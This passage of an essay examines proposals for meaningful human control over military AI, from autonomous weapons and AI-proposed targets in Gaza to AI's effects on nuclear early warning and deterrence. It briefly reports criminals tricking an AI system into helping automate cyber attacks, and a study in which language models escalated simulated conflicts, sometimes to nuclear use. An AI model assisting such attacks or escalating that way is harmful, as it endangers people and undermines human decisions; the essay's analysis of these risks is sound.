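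Another objection is that states will never agree on the exceptions. Amoroso and Tamburrini hoped the prospect of exceptions would win over governments that wanted to keep systems like Iron Dome. But each exception requires consensus, so a rival could block one and force the system's owner to choose between L2 and breaking the treaty. Few governments with such systems would sign on those terms. Negotiators could avoid the problem by writing the uncontroversial exceptions into the treaty, but states' failure in Geneva in November 2026 to agree even on a mandate for binding rules suggests that adding others later would be difficult.

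Switzerland proposed a less ambitious route, in which each state would enforce existing law by strictly reviewing its own weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that the US directive on autonomous weapons already resembles their model in places. It allows supervised autonomy for defending crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided the weapon does not select people as targets. But senior American officials can waive the policy, and other countries may apply different standards.

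Compliance would also be hard to check, because the same weapon may be able to operate at L3 or L5. In 2019 Amoroso and Tamburrini endorsed an earlier proposal under which states would keep records of every engagement and show them to a treaty organization when there is good reason to suspect a violation.

In *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, Jovana Davidovic (2025), a philosopher at the University of Iowa and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), argues that people can control AI in various ways and that workable policies require a careful taxonomy of them. According to PRIO's summary, *What kinds of human involvement are necessary*, this taxonomy should cover the purposes, types and targets of human engagement. Amoroso and Tamburrini supply part of it, with three purposes and five types of control. But their scale covers only the last steps before an attack, not the work of the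 people who choose the training data, test the system or decide how certain it must be before it reports a target.

### A fighter too fast to supervise

In a 2023 US Air Force test, an AI system flew a fighter in a dogfight against another fighter. Pilots on board could take over at any time but never needed to. The AI only flew the aircraft, but Tamburrini notes in his 2025 chapter that engineers could turn such a plane into an autonomous weapon by adding the ability to select and attack targets.

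Tamburrini doubts that anyone could properly supervise an autonomous plane in a dogfight. Signals from a ground station thousands of kilometers away would arrive too late. Controllers in nearby aircraft could react sooner, but the enemy could jam their signals or shoot them down. If the connection failed, the air force would have to abandon the mission or let the plane fight alone, and Tamburrini fears that commanders would cite military necessity to justify letting it fight.

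The 2021 model requires L1 or L2 for an attack on a crewed fighter, and allows at most L3 over an empty sea if states have agreed to it. An air force that followed this rule might lose to one that did not. The test does not show how large that disadvantage would be, but governments that expect a large one have a strong reason to reject the rule.

### When the machine only advises

Decision-support systems lack this autonomy, but Tamburrini came to think that human control could fail with them too. In *L'IA nell'azione bellica* ("AI in warfare", 2024), he argued that the conditions in which armed forces use these systems increasingly conflict with the need for human control. He developed the argument in the 2025 chapter and then with Amoroso and the international lawyer Diego Mauri in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (2026). The three call for "extended"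 meaningful human control, which would cover advice as well as autonomous attack.

Their main example comes from investigations by the magazines +972 and Local Call into Israel's bombing of Gaza after the Hamas massacre of October 7, 2023. According to the reports, the Israeli army used systems called Habsora ("the Gospel") and Lavender to produce lists of possible targets, which officers then approved or rejected. Anonymous sources said automation had raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. One compared the work to a factory and said superiors judged staff by the number of targets they produced. Another said reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a person marked by Lavender, only to check that the target was male.

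Lavender was reportedly wrong in about 10% of cases. If it marked 1,000 people, about 100 would be errors, and checking the target's sex would not catch any of the men among them. Amoroso and colleagues conclude that Israel accepted the virtual certainty of attacking people it had no right to attack, and so broke the law of war. That conclusion relies on anonymous accounts of how officers reviewed the lists. The 10% figure covers the people Lavender proposed as targets, and careful reviewers could have removed many of the mistakes before a strike. If the accounts are accurate, though, the reviewers had little chance to do so.

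Amoroso and colleagues explain such failures partly by automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output despite evidence against it. Researchers have found this bias in experiments on aviation and other work under time pressure. Amoroso and colleagues suggest several reasons why it might be strong in a targeting office:

- People short of time rely on quick, intuitive judgment. The proposed target is in front of them, while evidence against it takes effort to find.
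- The machine's proposal becomes an anchor, so that later judgments stay close to it.
- Junior officers copy superiors who approve proposals readily.
- An officer who overrules the machine and turns out to be wrong will take the blame, whereas one who follows it can blame the machine.

These explanations are plausible, but nobody tested the Israeli officers to confirm them. Selective deference is also a danger. Amoroso and colleagues cite research on public administration suggesting that people may follow a machine's advice when it confirms their stereotypes. A reviewer could then reject some proposals and still approve the wrong ones.

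### Does the 2021 model already cover advice?

If a program offers alternative targets and an officer chooses among them, the system is at L2, which the default permits. But if the program selects each target and the officer only approves or rejects it, the system is at L3 and needs an international exception. The reports on Habsora and Lavender describe the L3 arrangement.

Amoroso and Tamburrini allow L3 for targets chosen in advance because people have already made the targeting decision during planning. Lavender reportedly generated the names itself, so this exception would not apply. The 2021 model would therefore forbid the reported practice even if every officer had an hour to review each name.

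The default's weakness is at L2. An army could have its software present three targets at a time and order officers to choose one within 20 seconds. This would formally satisfy the default, but the choice would be hardly more meaningful than a quick approval. The 2021 article requires training and understandable information and warns of automation bias, but it sets no conditions on workload or on how superiors reward their staff.

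The 2026 chapter adds that people must be able to check the machine's conclusions, form an informed judgment of its advice, consider the likely effects of acting on it, and reject it. To make this possible, Amoroso and colleagues want designers to slow the process at the most serious decisions. They also want armed forces to define who is responsible for what and to train officers in "reflective skepticism" toward the software. They would prefer a treaty but would accept rules in national military manuals.

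The proposals are right that control depends on working conditions as well as on who triggers the weapon. But they give no minimum time for a review, and training will achieve little if commanders keep rewarding speed. An army that fears a faster enemy also has an incentive to remove the delays designers built in.

Newer software may make the levels harder to apply. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) argues that agents based on large language models pose a unique, perhaps unremovable, risk to human judgment in targeting. Armed forces are deploying them to combine data, analyze intelligence and manage battles. An officer might personally select a target, as at L1, but do so using a picture of the battlefield that an agent had assembled and interpreted.

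### The school in Minab

The American-Israeli war on Iran in 2026 is a disputed test case. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled system made by Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and excessive reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026).

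A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. That rate alone does not prove that anyone rushed, since many teams can work at once and planners may have prepared targets long before the war. The relevant question for Tamburrini's argument is whether a person reviewed the school as a target, with recent images and enough time to look at them. If someone did and still approved it, the failure may have been an ordinary human one. If the reviewers had only old data and a queue of other targets, they could not have been fail-safe actors, even if the software worked as Palantir intended. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

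## Artificial intelligence, cyber attacks and the risk of nuclear war

The time pressure that weakens human control over targeting is even more dangerous when the weapons are nuclear. Tamburrini (2023), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI*, describes three ways AI could increase the risk of nuclear war. It could make cyber attacks more destructive, introduce errors into early-warning systems, and undermine deterrence. All three concern a state's confidence that it could survive a nuclear attack and strike back. That confidence depends partly on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that detect attacks and carry orders to nuclear forces.

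### Cyber attacks and nuclear retaliation

In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government said it would consider using nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances, which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples were attacks on American or allied civilians and infrastructure, and attacks on nuclear forces or their command and warning systems. Because the review defined these attacks by their aims and effects rather than by the weapon used, Tamburrini asks whether a cyber attack could be one of them. Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, wrote in 2020 that it "most certainly could" if its physical effects were comparable to those of a significant conventional attack.

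Tamburrini finds that past attacks on civilian infrastructure fell far short of this. In 2015 hackers cut off power to more than 200,000 Ukrainian customers, but for six hours at most. In 2021 an attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, which supplied almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast, for a few days. In an earlier conference talk, *Nuclear weapons and the militarization of AI*, Tamburrini (2022) also mentioned Triton, malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could have allowed toxic leaks and explosions. Triton is a more worrying precedent than the other two attacks because it could have killed people.

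Tamburrini thinks the damage was modest partly because cyber attacks took a great deal of skilled manual work. AI could remove that limit and make attacks faster, more numerous and more destructive. This was still a forecast when he wrote. According to a 2021 book he cites, there was no publicly known case of anyone using machine learning to attack a system directly. In a 2016 American contest between automated hacking systems, even the winner was much weaker than human specialists.

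Attackers have since automated much of the work. In *Cybersecurity, AI amplifies an attack but does not drive it*, Valentini describes largely automated attacks documented by the AI company Anthropic, in which criminals tricked an AI system into helping them. Valentini warns against hastily calling such systems autonomous weapons. Dubber and Lazar (2025) are more alarmed. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, they argue that autonomous military cyber agents are a credible path to catastrophe.

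Tamburrini was therefore right about automation, but these reports of more break-ins do not show that attacks now cause physical damage on the scale of a bombing campaign, the level Ford's condition requires. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) similarly describes cyber attacks as usually less disastrous in themselves than nuclear war, but able in principle to cause disasters in almost every other domain.

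An attack on NC3 could be dangerous even if it destroyed nothing, because it could leave a government unsure whether its weapons would fail to launch when ordered or launch without an order. Tamburrini draws here on the American security scholar Herbert Lin, who has documented that many parts of the nuclear complex depend on vulnerable computers, including commercial products that outsiders can examine. Modernization can make this worse because every new function gives attackers something else to exploit. Keeping old equipment doesn't solve the problem, since Battistelli and colleagues report obsolete designs and persistent weaknesses in American military networks, including nuclear ones.

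During a crisis, a government that discovers an intruder in its warning network may be unable to tell spying from preparation for a first strike. Kimball (2026), who directs the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for disarmament, adds in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that the Pentagon plans to integrate nuclear and conventional command systems. An attack meant to hinder conventional operations could then look like an attack on the nuclear arsenal. Nuclear war seems more likely to start from this kind of misunderstanding than as retaliation for a power cut, because the misunderstanding depends on what the victim fears rather than how much damage the attacker does.

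### The early-warning dilemma

In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise on the technology, recommended using AI in early warning. AI would help detect launches and combine data from several sensors, which might eliminate some false alarms. Faster processing would also give leaders more time to decide. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, an article for the London think tank Chatham House, sees the same benefit and argues that leaders could use the extra time to de-escalate.

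Tamburrini replies that people must check an AI classifier's alarms. Such classifiers work statistically, so even a very accurate one will sometimes be wrong, and a single false report of incoming missiles could start a nuclear war. But a careful check may use up the minutes that the software saved, while a hasty one leaves people exposed to automation bias.

Errors by the machine are hard to rule out because real nuclear attacks have provided almost no data to train it on. Engineers would have to rely on missile tests, simulations and ordinary sensor readings. Messmer points out that a system trained on other crises may misread a nuclear one, which depends on the history and strategic culture of the states involved. An enemy might also use adversarial examples to cause errors.

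The opacity of deep neural networks is a further problem, because an officer needs to know why the system reported a launch. Software that produces explanations may not help. In his 2022 talk, Tamburrini described an experiment in which researchers slightly altered a picture of a truck. The system still recognized the truck, but its explanation now referred only to the cloudy sky behind it. A correct alarm could come with a misleading explanation, and an officer might reject the alarm as a result.

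A calculation shows why accuracy alone is not enough. The figures are illustrative and are not Tamburrini's. Suppose a system takes one reading a minute, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a false alarm. There are 525,600 minutes in a year, so a false alarm occurs about every 1.9 years. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack is 0.1% a year and that the system detects 99% of attacks. The expected number of alarms per year is then:

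- **False alarms:** 525,600 × 0.000001 = about 0.526
- **Genuine alarms:** 0.001 × 0.99 = about 0.001

Only about 0.2% of alarms are genuine. Cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold would raise that to only about 2%. The share is low mainly because attacks are so rare, which better software cannot change.

Combining sensors, as the commission proposed, could help much more. If a second sensor were equally accurate and its errors were independent, both would give a false alarm in the same minute only about once in two million years. But some causes may trigger false alarms in both. If this were true of just 1% of false alarms, both sensors would give a false alarm together about every 190 years, and an alarm from both would be genuine about 16% of the time. The benefit therefore depends on how different the sensors are, and running two AI systems trained on the same data might add little.

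Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose regulating this risk the way governments regulate nuclear reactors. States would agree on a maximum chance of accidental launch, such as one in ten million per year, and analysts would estimate whether a combination of software, backups and human checks met it. To meet that limit with the single sensor described above, the human checks could let through no more than about one false alarm in five million. Such reliability seems hard to demonstrate in frightened people with minutes to decide. Saltini and Pan accept that human behavior is difficult to quantify, and that even the lowest achievable risk might be too high.

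AI could still help in some cases despite Tamburrini's dilemma. If software saves five minutes and a proper check takes three, leaders still gain two. Software used only to double-check alarms from existing sensors cannot add false alarms of its own, though it could lead officers to dismiss a real attack. That mistake would be less harmful for a state whose submarines could retaliate afterwards. Messmer's case is therefore strongest where a state uses AI to double-check alarms and does not need to launch before enemy missiles arrive.

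### Petrov and common sense

On September 26, 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false and did not pass it on as an attack. The sensors had picked up sunlight reflected from clouds. Petrov later explained that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". According to Messmer, Petrov also knew that the system was new and relatively untested. The authorities later reprimanded him for breaking protocol.

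Tamburrini calls Petrov's judgment human common sense at its best. He wrote in 2023 that AI still lacked such common sense, and that logical and causal reasoning was beyond the most successful learning systems. This is out of date as a general claim about AI, because language models now work through long chains of explicit reasoning and can easily explain why an attack with five missiles would be odd. But Petrov's story is famous, so that explanation is weak evidence of how a model would handle a false alarm unlike any in its training data.

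In July 2026 Kimball argued that language models were too brittle and opaque to trust with intelligence analysis for nuclear decisions. A launch detector might also be a much narrower program than a language model, with no knowledge of politics or strategy. Tamburrini's conclusion therefore holds in a weaker form. AI can display common sense, but nobody should count on it in a crisis without precedent.

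The case is also weaker evidence for human judgment than it may seem, because another officer might have followed protocol. Petrov had good reason to distrust Oko. An officer whose AI system had been right for years would have much less reason to doubt it, so a better system could make the human check less effective.

### Submarines, deepfakes and conventional defeat

Tamburrini's third group of risks concerns deterrence. A country is less likely to strike first if it expects nuclear retaliation, and missile submarines make retaliation likely because they are hard to find. AI could help an enemy find them. The American Sea Hunter, an unmanned surface vessel, came out of a program to follow submarines autonomously, and its developers want it to follow them for up to three months. Boeing's Orca, an unmanned submarine, can also take part in such missions. These vessels are meant to detect a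 submarine as it leaves port or passes through a narrow strait, and then stay with it. Tamburrini cites an Australian National University report according to which the oceans are at least likely to become "transparent" by the 2050s.

Tracking one submarine does not disarm a country. If an enemy had an independent 90% chance of tracking each of four submarines, it would have only about a 66% chance of tracking all four. Few governments would risk a nuclear attack on those odds. But a breakthrough in detection could expose the whole fleet at once, and even the fear of one could be dangerous. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warns that a loss of confidence in retaliation could increase the incentive to strike first. Kimball adds that governments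 might respond by building more weapons.

Better AI makes this danger worse, though it might reduce errors in early warning. A government that no longer trusts its submarines to survive has more reason to launch its other missiles on warning, and so depends more on its alarms being right.

Tamburrini also fears that deepfakes, realistic videos or recordings made with AI, could weaken deterrence by making leaders such as Vladimir Putin or Donald Trump look inconsistent or irrational, and so making their threats to retaliate less credible. This effect is doubtful in ordinary times, since governments have their own intelligence and long experience of each other's leaders. Shanahan worries about fake orders or announcements during a crisis, which seem more dangerous because there is little time to verify them.

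The 2022 talk adds the danger of a "catalytic" war, which a third party sets off between two nuclear powers. An outsider might simulate a nuclear attack, or hack one power's autonomous weapons and send them against the other's strategic forces. Deepfakes and cyber attacks would make this kind of deception easier, and the two governments might have only minutes to work out that neither had intended to attack.

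Autonomous weapons could also lead to nuclear threats by giving one side a large conventional advantage, since a nuclear-armed opponent might threaten nuclear use to avoid defeat. This is one of the wide consequentialist reasons for restricting such weapons, but any decisive conventional advantage could have the same effect. Requiring a person to approve every target would lower this risk only if it reduced the advantage.

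### Keeping the launch decision human

The National Security Commission recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only human beings can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and seek similar commitments from Russia and China. Tamburrini agrees, because AI is brittle when circumstances change. All five nuclear powers recognized by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have since made statements along these lines, as Kimball documents:

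- **France, Britain and the United States (2022):** They will maintain human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use.
- **China and the United States (November 2024):** Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- **Russia (May 2026):** Human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in its nuclear policy.
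- **The United States (2026):** It will always keep a human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use.

The word "informing" extends human control to the warnings and assessments that reach a leader, while the statement by Xi and Biden covers only the final decision. None of these statements is a treaty, and Saltini and Pan note that there is no simple way to verify such promises. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly urged nuclear-armed states to adopt policies that keep any NC3 system containing AI under human control.

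Tamburrini considers human launch authority insufficient because a president who decides alone may still act on a machine's mistake. Petrov's superiors would have kept full authority even if Petrov had passed on the alarm. The officer who approves a target after 20 seconds faces a similar problem, but the consequences of a mistaken nuclear launch may be impossible to limit.

Shanahan applies the point to systems outside NC3 as well. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 NC3 systems, and many conventional sensors and intelligence networks also influence what leaders believe. An error in one can spread to others, and the people who make nuclear decisions may not know that AI shaped the information in front of them. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3, but thought its use in neighboring systems was almost certain. In March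 2026 the commander of US nuclear forces told Congress that AI, used to analyze large streams of data, was "now integral" to the command's mission.

Lin (2025), in *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, gives an example from outside nuclear command, an American warship that used its Aegis defense system to fire a missile in a 2008 anti-satellite mission. Aegis is highly automated, and its manufacturer is adding AI. Destroying an early-warning satellite could look like the start of a nuclear strike, but no government has promised to keep a human in the loop for attacks on satellites, and a promise about nuclear launches would not prevent such an attack.

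Research on escalation gives some support to these concerns. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) warns that AI may increase the risk of miscalculation and affect decisions that could lead to nuclear escalation if it pushes decision-makers to react faster. Astrid Rassegna (2026), an Italian policy journal, describes a study of five language models in simulated international conflicts. The models tended toward arms races and, in a few cases, deployed nuclear weapons, which they justified in terms of deterrence and striking first. The simulation shows that AI advice can be dangerous even when a person makes the final decision, but it cannot show how leaders would treat such advice, and newer models may choose differently.

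Shanahan recommends studying these indirect influences, disclosing any use of generative AI in nuclear assessments, and prohibiting applications that prove too dangerous. Shanahan also thinks AI could benefit early warning, arms control monitoring and weapon safety. Tamburrini is also interested in monitoring and, in the 2022 talk, proposed a ban on cyber attacks against critical infrastructure, including nuclear systems. But he concludes that the new risks show further limits of deterrence and add to the case for non-proliferation and disarmament.

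That conclusion is reasonable, since no safeguard can guarantee that a warning system will never fail, and a world without nuclear weapons could not start a nuclear war by mistake, but getting there is difficult. A country that cut its fleet from four submarines to one would be easier to disarm in a surprise attack, so better submarine tracking could make deep cuts riskier unless all sides reduced together. Kimball recommends steps that would reduce the danger while the weapons still exist. Giving up plans for prompt retaliation would address the early-warning problem more directly than disarmament, because leaders could wait to see whether an attack was real. Kimball would also keep AI warning systems physically disconnected from launch systems and ban AI from choosing nuclear targets.

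Governments have moved away from arms control. New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, expired in 2026, and that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty was the third in a row to end without consensus. Tamburrini had called for permanent forums where computer scientists and others could discuss AI and nuclear stability, and experts have begun to meet. Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* brought together 20 specialists in July 2026. Three days later, according to the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration*, an assembly of more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, adopted a declaration on AI and nuclear war. But Kimball says the major nuclear powers have yet to hold sustained talks on what keeping a human in the loop would mean in practice.
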